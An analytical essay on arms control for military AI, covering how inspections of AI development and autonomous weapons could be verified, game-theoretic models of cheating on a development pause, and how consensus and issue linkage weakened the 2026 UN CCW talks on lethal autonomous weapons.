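Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without any inspections, because battleships took years to build in open docks, where spies could count them. They failed to limit aircraft and armies. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so a limit on aircraft would have needed inspectors, whom Britain did not want. The Admiralty admitted in 1932 that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", a shortage that was tolerable only while other countries did not know about it.

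In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The two sides reached agreement after narrowing the inspections. One American idea was to place a sensor at a single missile plant. It would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

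Coe and Vaynman's three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so they are important cases, but that share does not show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can also easily object that inspections are dangerous. The Admiralty's embarrassment about its empty stores is harder to dismiss, because it appears in an internal memorandum that was not meant to impress foreigners.

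### Telling military technology from civilian

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines two properties of a technology that can make the trade-off worse. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, judging by how the equipment looks, how it is made, where it is located and how quickly its owner could convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors must look more closely when military and civilian versions look alike, and each inspection reveals more about other things when the technology is widely used.

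Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapon technologies into 29 cases, because some technologies changed over time. States had the least success reaching agreements on technologies that were both hard to distinguish and widely used, a combination they call the "dead zone". Five cases fell there: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology after 1970. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

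Civilian nuclear power is also hard to distinguish from a weapons programme, at least until a late stage. But because nuclear technology is niche, an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about the rest of the country's military, such as its tanks. This helps explain why so many states allow inspections.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian? | How integrated is it? | What would an inspection give away? |
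|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Yes: satellites can see it, and space rockets launch from quite different sites | Little: a few strategic missions | Mostly facts about missiles |
| Drone | Often not: many military models resemble commercial ones | Highly, in both armies and industry | Designs, factories and wartime production capacity |
| Targeting software | Not from outside; perhaps yes for someone who can read the code and data | Highly within the armed forces | What the sensors can see, what the army looks for and how to fool it |
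| General AI model | Hardly: the same model can draft a letter or help plan a strike | Highly, in both | Trade secrets and military plans |

The last two rows extend Vaynman and Volpe's scheme. Their data exclude technologies that only form part of a weapon or improve one, and they discuss AI only in their conclusion, where they expect these problems to "doom the prospects for cooperation". Five cases are weak evidence for such a firm forecast. Still, a general AI model does not seem to fit anywhere else in their scheme.

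How easily a weapon can be distinguished from other technology can change. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, in large part because Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had grown larger, and Washington stopped demanding inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this breakthrough to better satellites. Governments might similarly make some military AI easier to recognise, for instance by putting autonomous weapons only in distinctive aircraft. But unlike a silo, the same software could be loaded onto an ordinary drone.

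### Finding out too late

Inspections also have to catch cheating in time. Suppose that cheating goes unseen for *L* rounds. It then pays as much as a lead that the rival needs *L* rounds to close: 4 in each of those rounds and 2 afterwards. Restraint, at 3 a round, is at least as good if

4(1 − *w*ᴸ) + 2*w*ᴸ ≤ 3,

which means that *w*ᴸ must be at least 0.5, and *w* at least 0.5^(1/*L*).

| Rounds before the rival notices (*L*) | Weight on the next round needed for restraint |
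|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

In other words, a state must care about the day its cheating is discovered at least half as much as it cares about today. If a government sees a 5% chance each month that war or a political break will end the agreement anyway, and discounts the future for no other reason, its *w* is 0.95 a month. To deter it from cheating, its rival must be able to notice a violation within about 13 months. The time the rival needs to build a response counts too. If the rival takes three rounds to notice and three more to respond, the threshold for *w* rises to 0.89.

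Spies could report that a navy was building forbidden battleships years before the ships were finished. Cheating can be much faster with military AI, because an army could remove a drone's request for human approval in an overnight software update. An inspection therefore shows only what the software did when it was examined.

There may be no violation to detect in peacetime. A state could obey the rule for years, keep another version of the software on a server, and install it on the first day of a war, when the threat to end the agreement would hardly deter anyone. But the army would have to test that version beforehand and train crews to rely on it, and inspectors would probably learn more from the traces of those tests and exercises than from the code.

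### Counting chips

Most research on verifying AI agreements deals with the data centres where companies train and run large models, which are easier to find than military AI systems. The notes to a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggest that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are.

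Inspectors can know where a data centre is without knowing what its chips are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four things inspectors have to confirm: that a country trained and used its declared models as it claims, that those models have the required properties, that all computing time in known data centres is accounted for, and that nobody is hiding other large stocks of chips.

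They then describe six largely independent ways of gathering the evidence:

- security features inside the chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things like power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

Each of these six methods could in principle verify compliance alone, so a cheat might have to defeat all of them. But when Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025, after a literature review and 18 expert interviews, many of the technologies had not yet been built or stress-tested. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but how well they worked would depend on how many people knew about the cheating and how loyal those people were.

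Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reached a similar view. If governments let them in, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once, but most other methods needed years of research. One of the more promising would let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside world. That is fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow to join a large training run. A determined state might respond by spreading a secret run across many sites with a few thousand chips each, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres as well. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments badly want an agreement, but governments have not appeared to want one that much in the talks on autonomous weapons so far.

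### Why a pause gets harder to police

A freeze on AI development could also become less stable over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) models two countries that stop building more capable AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. The country that starts six months behind initially makes 81% of its progress by absorbing what the leader has already worked out, but it has less left to absorb as it catches up.

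A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level of capability. If it waits two years, it needs only 5.74 months because it has more chips by then. The time available to notice the cheating and respond therefore falls by about half, even though the capability gap has not changed during those two years.

Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter cheating and whether the two countries would pay for it. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a race 1.0 and a successful secret breakout 3.2. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection within the available time reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. If monitoring produces an average of *m* findings a month and the available time is *T* months, the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−*mT*). So *m* must be at least 0.383/*T*, which means that less time requires more monitoring.

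Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and Gan assumes that each unit of monitoring, *m*, subtracts 27 from that gain. Neither country will accept monitoring that subtracts more than 1.5, so the upper limit on *m* is 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed | Most that both will pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.056 |
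| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.056 |

The lines cross at month 18.9, after which the agreement no longer holds. That date depends heavily on numbers Gan chose for illustration. Halving the price of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, while doubling the price prevents the agreement from starting. A two-month delay in responding brings the date forward to month 10.9. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, the agreement cannot start at the baseline price. Gan also tried the catastrophe risks from the scenario behind the model, which are much higher than those in the basic game. The agreement then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4, because early in the pause the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart such a dangerous race.

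The direction of the result seems more reliable than the dates, at least if chips keep accumulating and the resources needed for monitoring don't fall. Even the basic version is optimistic about monitoring in two ways. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the danger of exposing secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. And a 32% chance of detection makes cheating unattractive on average, but 68% of attempts would still succeed, and a defence ministry that feared a decisive breakthrough would want much better odds.

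### Checking how armies use AI

All of this concerns the development of large models, and even a perfect system for policing that development could fail to cover most military AI. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Software that recognises trucks does not need thousands of chips for months, so inspectors could account for every large data centre in the world and learn nothing about such software.

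Some military uses do rely on large models. American forces, for example, used Claude to help identify targets in Iran. Monitoring those uses would mean reading an army's questions to its software during a war, when the trade-off between transparency and security is probably at its worst.

Monitoring devices could also be built into the weapons themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers adapting secure devices, designed for chips in data centres, to military systems such as drones. If a device only reports, its owner can stop the reports and break the rules at any time, though the arrangement might last if both sides want it and can respond in kind. A device that enforces the rules would give a firmer guarantee. However, the American government will not let its own suppliers keep the power to disable AI that its forces depend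 on, so it would hardly accept an enforcement device under an agreement with Russia or China.

Inspectors can check some promises about nuclear weapons by taking physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which looked alike from the outside but which inspectors told apart by their neutron emissions. No comparable measurement exists for a neural network, and research into the inner workings of AI models is not yet mature enough to provide evidence that all experts would accept.

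The remaining kinds of evidence are more limited. A government can declare its procedures, including who must approve a strike and what the operator must see first. Rivals can compare the declaration with manuals and exercises and ask about discrepancies, but they cannot see whether a tired crew follows the procedures in combat.

Other governments would learn more from a weapon's test records, but a record of the conditions in which the weapon fails would also help them defeat it. A state could more safely disclose what kinds of test it requires and confirm that the weapon passed them. This would be useful mainly between governments that already partly trust each other.

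Logs are probably the most promising of these records. A control station can record what the sensors detected, what the software proposed and when a person approved it. Outsiders would need to see the log only if something went wrong. A trustworthy log could have shown whether a human approved the alleged Kargu-2 attacks in Libya.

The army under investigation owns the log and could alter it. To make later changes detectable, the army could deposit a digital fingerprint of each log with a neutral body soon after an operation. If someone then altered the file, the fingerprint would no longer match. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the log's contents, so the army exposes nothing in advance, which eases the trade-off between transparency and security. However, a matching fingerprint does not prove that the log was truthful or complete in the first place, and a government could still refuse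 to show the log to investigators.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states should try to govern behaviour instead of capabilities. Rivals can often see where a drone flies and what it hits, but they learn of a violation only after the damage is done. Human control, the central demand of many treaty supporters, is also a rule of behaviour, but it is unusually hard to observe because the explosion looks the same whether or not a person approved the target. Rules about where armed drones may fly, or which sites no army may attack by any means, would be easier to check because they don't depend on what happened inside the machine.

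### Agreements without inspectors

Treaty supporters can fairly answer that many agreements work without inspections. Vaynman and Volpe count eight cases, including warships and laser weapons, in which states accepted limits and relied on their own intelligence to check compliance. But states could check from a distance in those cases because the military versions were easy to recognise.

A promise may need less checking if each side would keep it anyway. For example, a government that feared an accidental nuclear war would keep humans in charge of its launches even without an agreement. But its incentives could change in a crisis, and its rival would have no way to see the change. A government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders may start to want an automatic response, which is roughly why the Soviet Union built Perimeter.

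Other promises need few inspectors because violations are easy to see. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons on the battlefield, which is much easier to observe than their production. Observers can less often tell that a weapon is acting autonomously. If hundreds of drones without cables keep choosing targets while jamming blocks every radio link, they are presumably attacking without human approval. But someone who sees one drone strike one truck can't tell whether a person approved the strike.

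The law of war also forbids attacks on civilians, although no inspectors check in advance that armies will comply. Where it works, it does so through training, military lawyers and courts. A treaty on human control could work the same way, by changing how law-abiding armies buy and use weapons. It would do much less for a government whose main fear is that a rival will cheat. Much of the disagreement over verification comes from these different aims. Austria can regard an unverified treaty as a gain for civilians, while a Pentagon planner sees a limit that binds only the side that complies.

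The planner's objection is a good reason to refuse a ban on possessing autonomous weapons, but a weaker reason to refuse voluntary standards, under which a country gives up far less. The passages on reliability and human review that American and Russian diplomats removed from the Geneva text were standards of this kind. Because the experts worked by consensus, the removal applied to every other country as well.

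## How does the need for consensus weaken an agreement?

Under a consensus rule, the least willing state can limit how far an agreement goes. The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal described this problem in *The Politics of International Fisheries Management* (1980), a study of how governments managed fishing in the north-east Atlantic. His "law of the least ambitious program" holds that collective action will go no further than the least enthusiastic party accepts. The law applies when every important party has to agree and all of them judge a proposal only on its own merits.

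The CCW meets the first condition because any of its 128 members can block a text. The second condition holds less strictly because governments sometimes accept a text they dislike in return for something else.

### A worked example

Suppose five states are negotiating rules on autonomous weapons, and the strength of the rules can range from 0 to 10. The maximum strengths the states would accept are 9, 8, 7, 4 and 1. In the same order, they hold 5, 5, 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the relevant military capability, so the most powerful state is also the least willing to accept strong rules. Multiplying the strength of a treaty's rules by the share of capability they cover gives a rough measure of how much restraint the treaty would bring.

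| Strength of the rules | States that would join | Share of capability covered | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 10% | 0.8 |
| 7 | 3 | 20% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 100% | 1.0 |

Consensus produces rules of strength 1, although three of the five states would accept a strength of 7. A treaty of strength 4 that left out the strongest state would score twice as high. A treaty of strength 7 would also score higher than consensus, even though it would cover only a fifth of the total capability.

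Diplomats spend so much effort on the last holdout because winning it over would strengthen a consensus agreement. If they could persuade the strongest state to accept rules of strength 2, consensus would score 2.0, as much as the best treaty without that state.

The example so far assumes that each state decides independently, but a state that worries about relative gains may refuse to bind itself while a stronger rival stays free. If the other four will join only when the strongest does, the treaties at 7 and 4 have no members and score 0, so weak rules for everyone are the best result available. If only the state with 30 per cent sets this condition, the treaty at 4 loses that state and drops to 0.8, while the treaty at 7 still scores 1.4. The best available result therefore depends heavily on what the middling powers would do without the United States, which they have not yet had to decide.

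States can also do both. If all five accept rules of strength 1 and the other four separately agree on rules of strength 4, the index reaches 2.5. But governments may treat the weak agreement as a reason to put off the stronger one.

The index counts rules of strength 4 as four times as valuable as rules of strength 1, which may not be right. It also weights states by capability, but capability is a poor guide to how a state will use it, so a small country fighting a war with autonomous drones may deserve more weight than a large one at peace. The index does not account for cheating, a treaty's influence on states that never join it, or the danger to states that restrain themselves while the strongest does not. It also counts rules in full even if the members would have followed them anyway.

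### Compliance and depth

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom took up this last problem in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars, notably Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, had observed that governments keep most of their treaties without much threat of punishment, and concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. Downs and his colleagues replied that governments may keep their treaties because the treaties ask for little. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, so a state can comply fully with a shallow agreement while changing little.

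Deep agreements are harder to keep because cheating on them pays better. The repeated prisoner's dilemma can illustrate this. Let *d* be the depth of the agreement. An arms race again gives each state 2, mutual restraint gives each 2 + *d*, and a state that cheats while its rival holds back gets 2 + *d* + *d*². (At *d* = 1 these are the scores of 2, 3 and 4 from the earlier game.) Restraint is worthwhile if *w*, the weight a state gives to the next round, is at least

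*d*²/(*d* + *d*²) = *d*/(1 + *d*).

At a depth of 0.25 the threshold is only 0.2, so even a very short-sighted government would comply, but at a depth of 3 it rises to 0.75. The squared term is an assumption that makes the temptation to cheat grow faster than the benefit of restraint. That seems plausible for weapons, since being the only state with autonomous drones is worth more when others have given them up more thoroughly.

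States that cannot monitor or punish each other tend to sign shallow agreements and then keep them. If every party complied with a future agreement on military AI, that alone would not show the agreement had changed anything, and a stricter treaty that a few members broke might have achieved more.

An agreement's depth can change after states sign it, however. The passages on reliability that American diplomats removed in September 2026 resembled the Pentagon's own directive, so they would have required little change from the United States at the time. They would have required more if the Pentagon had later loosened the directive. A rule that requires little at first can still make it harder for a government to weaken its policy later.

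### Ways to weaken a text

Negotiators seldom need to reject a rule outright, because they can change a verb, add a condition or leave a question open. The chair of the GGE, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained many such changes to delegates on 3 September 2026. A machine-generated transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records his reasons. Most of the examples in this section come from that session.

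| Method | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Vaguer verbs | Instead of ensuring that people understand a weapon, states would ensure that it "can be understood" | States no longer have to show that anyone understood it |
| Qualifiers | The chair rewrote several paragraphs to reflect "varying national obligations" | Each state goes only as far as its own commitments do |
| Restating existing law | Türkiye accepted the word "must" only where it described duties that states already had | A government can agree without changing anything |
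| Undecided legal status | The elements were for an instrument "without prejudging its nature" | One side can expect a treaty and the other a set of guidelines |
| Postponement | The chair dropped a paragraph and suggested that it could return in future negotiations | The dispute continues, and so does the practice |

In den Bosch, the chair, dropped that paragraph because he could find no acceptable verb for it. Some delegations rejected "shall", which sounds like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. Austria regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other issues. A consensus rule can therefore weaken a text without anyone using a veto, since no delegation had yet formally blocked the report and the chair was removing what he expected somebody to block.

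A state that dislikes a text can also let it pass and then put its own interpretation on the record, as Türkiye did the next day. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and that its references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard. It added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Under this interpretation, Türkiye was in full compliance as soon as the group adopted the report.

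Some of these changes were reasonable. Türkiye and the United States have not joined Additional Protocol I of 1977, which contains many of the detailed rules on targeting and a duty to review new weapons, so a text that presented those rules as binding on every state by treaty would have been inaccurate. But a delegation can also use legal precision to remove something it dislikes, and outsiders may struggle to tell the difference.

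### The September report

Some of the language that disappeared in September had been dropped once before. Ahead of the first session of 2026, some participants complained that the draft no longer included previously agreed wording on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a civil society newsletter on the talks. The wording was back by July. In a working paper for the final session, the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), drew attention to a paragraph that required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Traceability and explainability would help investigators reconstruct what a weapon did and why it selected a target.

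The final session began on 31 August. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a first draft of the report from 7 July and a revised one from 3 September, the day before the session was due to end. When In den Bosch asked for reactions to the revision, about a dozen delegations said they could accept it or something close to it. Switzerland called it the minimum needed to move forward. Brazil said that diluting it further would be untenable, and Belgium said that the only way to build from there was up.

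Russia wanted to study the new passages and do some "fine-tuning". The American delegate was content with the structure and described the remaining work as largely technical. The delegate said the text had to state legal principles correctly and make clear where it went beyond the law.

This exchange left the draft's supporters in the weaker bargaining position. They had announced that they would settle for the draft, so they had few demands left to trade, while Russia and the United States had made no such announcement and could keep asking for changes. Automated Decision Research recorded that a year earlier Brazil had told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the then-current text was already enough to fulfil the group's mandate.

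In den Bosch moved the paragraphs on human control to an informal meeting that evening. On Friday he suspended the formal session and proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that lets delegates continue past a deadline. IANS, citing the Washington Post, reported that American and Russian diplomats then spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day, with the UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number that many other countries sent. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, adds that smaller delegations struggled to respond as the two teams rapidly rewrote the text.

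The Post relied on three anonymous sources and documents it had reviewed, and neither government commented. If the account is right, staffing mattered as well as the veto. Every delegation had the same right to object, but a small one might not have had a legally trained member awake to notice that a clause had changed.

By the time the group adopted its report, the following had gone:

- the requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner;
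- a provision on ethical considerations;
- human review, before an attack, of military targets that AI had identified;
- the references to traceability and explainability;
- references to the design and development of the weapons.

The last two items come from a list by Human Rights Watch, which also noted that the legal framework had narrowed from international law in general to international humanitarian law. This change excludes human rights law, which would matter most if police or border guards used such weapons.

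The report kept the basic requirement of human control and judgment, and the restrictions on systems that cannot operate within the law of war. In den Bosch later said that the report also requires people to be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. It may therefore keep part of the predictability requirement in different words, although a commander can understand that a weapon is erratic and still decide to use it.

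The definition of the weapons shows more clearly how small groups of states got their way. Most states opposed limiting it to "lethal" weapons and saw no need to add "identify" to "select and engage". The final wording includes both restrictions, covering only systems that can kill and that do so by "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without an operator's intervention.

The majority did get something in return. Some delegations had wanted the definition to depend on what a weapon was designed to do, or on its primary function. In den Bosch put on record that the group had not adopted those proposals and that the definition depends on what the system can do. A drone built to destroy radars would fall within it if the drone could also kill. This doesn't fit the strictest version of Underdal's law, under which the narrowest definition should have won. States that had refused to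 drop "lethal" still accepted a broad reading of the word, presumably because they wanted a report.

Vague wording can also broaden what a text covers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of December 2025 described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology, whereas the final report refers only to weapons and components "operating together". In den Bosch maintained that the new wording means the same thing and avoids terms that delegations understand differently. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. A modern army may link many sensors, analytical programs and weapons in a network, and different components may find targets from one day to the next. Read literally, the final wording could make a sensor part of an autonomous weapon just because it can feed data to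 one, and the sensor might then need a legal review. It is unclear whether governments intended this. Sari calls the result a mixed success because they agreed on the wording but put off deciding what it meant.

The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced on 5 September that 128 states had reached consensus, before the text was public. A week later, at the preparatory meeting for the November conference, In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result". Austria told the same meeting that the outcome was well below its expectations and complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the lack of guidance on how to apply human judgment in practice. France was more satisfied but listed questions experts still had to settle, including whether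 a weapon may alter the limits of its own mission.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The experts had left the next step to the CCW's members, who received two competing proposals before their conference opened on 16 November. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes the more ambitious one, in which Austria, Brazil and five other states called for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year.

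The second came from Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee. His draft mandate of 23 October allowed 15 days of negotiation a year in 2027 and 2028, up from 10 under the old mandate. It still aimed for a treaty, in the form of a "draft protocol". The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). On 29 October, a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations, with both countries voting against.

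Russia delayed the conference's agenda on the first day by objecting to observers. Early in the week, a clear majority backed the proposal for a protocol by 2028. The bargaining then moved behind closed doors. The fullest account comes from Løvold's newsletter for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so Løvold's judgments about motives call for some caution. The sequence of wordings is easier to trust because diplomats in the room saw the later ones on a screen.

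| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiations on a "draft protocol", to finish by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A "protocol"; then a partly binding instrument with "the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption |
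| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

According to the official record of the CCW's previous annual meeting (United Nations, 2025), the experts' old task was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". Restoring the phrase "consider and formulate" would have given them a task close to the one they had just finished.

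The majority made most of the concessions on Friday night, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow that would allow negotiations of any kind. In the corridors, delegates suspected a two-level game, the political scientist Robert Putnam's 1988 term for diplomacy in which negotiators have to satisfy their own side at home as well as their foreign counterparts. A diplomat whose government has left no room for compromise can be in a strong position, because the others must either give way or leave without an agreement. Nobody outside the Russian delegation can tell whether its instructions were that strict.

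Dropping the word "protocol" in November weakened the CCW's mandate more than using "elaborate" rather than "negotiate". A mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and its work produced a treaty five years later. But that mandate named a convention as the goal, while the CCW's names only an "instrument".

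A mandate that doesn't call for a binding agreement can still lead to one, though it doesn't make one more likely. In 2002, CCW members told an expert group to negotiate an "instrument" on explosive remnants of war, without saying it would be binding, and a year later they adopted it as a protocol. But by then the main military powers were willing to accept a binding agreement.

Under the final decision, the GGE will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument. It will then recommend whether members should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist, a legal news service. An opponent can therefore object to a provision during drafting, to a recommendation that the text be binding, and to adoption of the text.

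Every state at the conference had a veto, including Austria and Brazil, but the states that wanted a treaty made nearly all the concessions. A veto gives the most leverage to the states that mind failure least. The experts' mandate was expiring, so without a decision the CCW talks would have had no clear future. Governments content with the existing law could accept that outcome more easily than those that wanted a treaty.

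Russia and the United States did have something to lose if the work left the CCW. Both had said in September that they wanted it to continue there, and Russia had called discussions elsewhere counterproductive. Treaty supporters could therefore threaten to leave, but the threat was less convincing because some of them wanted to stay. South Africa, which favoured negotiations, had warned in September against moving them out of the convention.

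### Two readings of the outcome

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called the November decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, defended the decision as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. He noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate mandate for a treaty impossible.

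The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that members had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered-down. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said that governments were putting off the problem for another two years. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, pointed out that they had agreed to talk about it for a fourteenth year.

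Both readings are accurate, but they compare the decision with different things. The decision was a modest advance on the experts' old task, since they must now draft an instrument and not just list elements that it might contain. Compared with what a majority had supported a few days earlier, it was a heavy defeat for treaty supporters, who lost the binding form and any promise that the text would contain prohibitions. Thöni was right that he could not have obtained more under the rules, which explains the outcome but doesn't show that two more years of drafting will help.

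How much harm a delay does also depends on events outside the conference. Løvold cited reports of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine, and Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. If armies adopt such weapons widely by 2028, more governments will have programmes to protect and fewer may want strict rules. Two years is not long by the standards of arms control, though, and battlefield evidence could also show which restrictions are practical.

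### The American and Russian reasons

In September the United States made a mainly legal argument. Because states belong to different treaties, it said, a common text has to separate what the law requires from what some governments would like it to require. The United States also wanted more time on the questions the experts had left open. It argued that voluntary exchanges about national practice would keep the work up to date and would themselves build confidence.

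Governments and courts may later cite a text that 128 states adopted by consensus as evidence of what the law is, even if the text was never binding. A state that expects to follow the rules therefore has good reason to make sure the text gets the law right. But this is a better reason to reword a provision than to delete it. The experts' mandate covered "other possible measures" as well as elements of an instrument, so the report could have listed reliability or human review of targets as good practice without presenting either as a legal duty.

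Russia holds that existing humanitarian law is enough, that autonomy could spare civilians, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. In an earlier working paper cited by Jurist, Russia also argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

Autonomous weapons may well turn out to be more accurate than frightened soldiers in some situations. That would be a reason to permit them in those situations, which is roughly what the two-tier approach would do. If existing law is sufficient, a text that spells it out should place few new limits on Russia. The sufficiency of the law alone therefore doesn't easily explain Russia's objection to "prohibitions and restrictions", particularly as these words appear in the CCW's full title. Russia may have feared that negotiators would go beyond existing law once they had started, and many of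 them did intend to.

### The case for consensus

Several states not known for blocking consensus also defended the consensus rule in September, or at least the forum that uses it. India valued the CCW because it brings major military powers together with a wider membership. South Korea wanted all the major states involved so that the work would stay practical and effective. Japan hoped for rules that could win consensus among the 128 members, "including major players". They worried that rules the main military powers reject might change little on the battlefield.

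The index from the worked example supports them if other states refuse to move without the strongest, or if patient diplomacy can raise what the strongest will accept. There is some evidence that diplomacy can do this. The United States had long treated human control and judgment as useful ways of complying with the law rather than as legal requirements. In September it joined a consensus that they are needed for compliance, and its delegate praised the text for explaining "the necessity" of both. That is a real change of language, even though the United States has always opposed a fixed threshold of control and the report does not set one.

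This kind of progress is slow. CCW members took seven years to get from the eleven principles of 2019 to the September report, which India described as building on them. A consensus rule also keeps reluctant governments in the talks, because they know nobody can outvote them. Their lawyers and officers then help write the text, which may make the agreement easier for their armies to apply.

But Downs and his colleagues' warning also applies to consensus texts. Rules may change little if the major powers reject them, or if those powers first reduce them to what they already do. Their consent is most valuable when it commits them to something they would otherwise have avoided or might later have abandoned. By that standard, the American shift on human control has some value, but Türkiye said that its own consent changed nothing.

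Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of members can call a conference on a new protocol. That would stop a single state from blocking the start of negotiations, but it could probably still block the protocol's adoption. The conference has to adopt a protocol the same way states adopted the original convention, which was by consensus. Inside the CCW, treaty supporters would still need to get the least willing state to accept more. They could try better arguments, or offer it something it wants in a different dispute.

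## How does tying issues together block agreement?

Issue linkage means making agreement on one matter depend on what happens in another. Treaty supporters could use it to win over a state that gains nothing from limits on autonomous weapons by offering it something it wants in another dispute. But a government can also use linkage to delay an agreement it does not object to until it gets what it wants elsewhere. The alternative is compartmentalisation, in which governments negotiate one matter on its merits while their other disputes continue.

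Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that in most of the well-known attempts at linkage at the time, a country with a dominant position or a veto in one area tried to use it as leverage in others. Drawing on the economics of exchange, they pointed out that governments can also use linkage to trade concessions, much as people trade goods, and that both sides can end up better off.

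### A package that helps both sides

Suppose state A wants a rule on military AI that state B slightly dislikes. B wants a trade concession that A dislikes, such as looser export controls on chips. The scores measure each state's gain or loss compared with having no agreement.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| AI rule | +3 | −1 |
| Trade concession | −2 | +4 |
| Both together | +1 | +3 |

B would reject the AI rule by itself, and A would reject the trade concession by itself. A deal that combines them leaves both states better off, because each gives up something the other values more.

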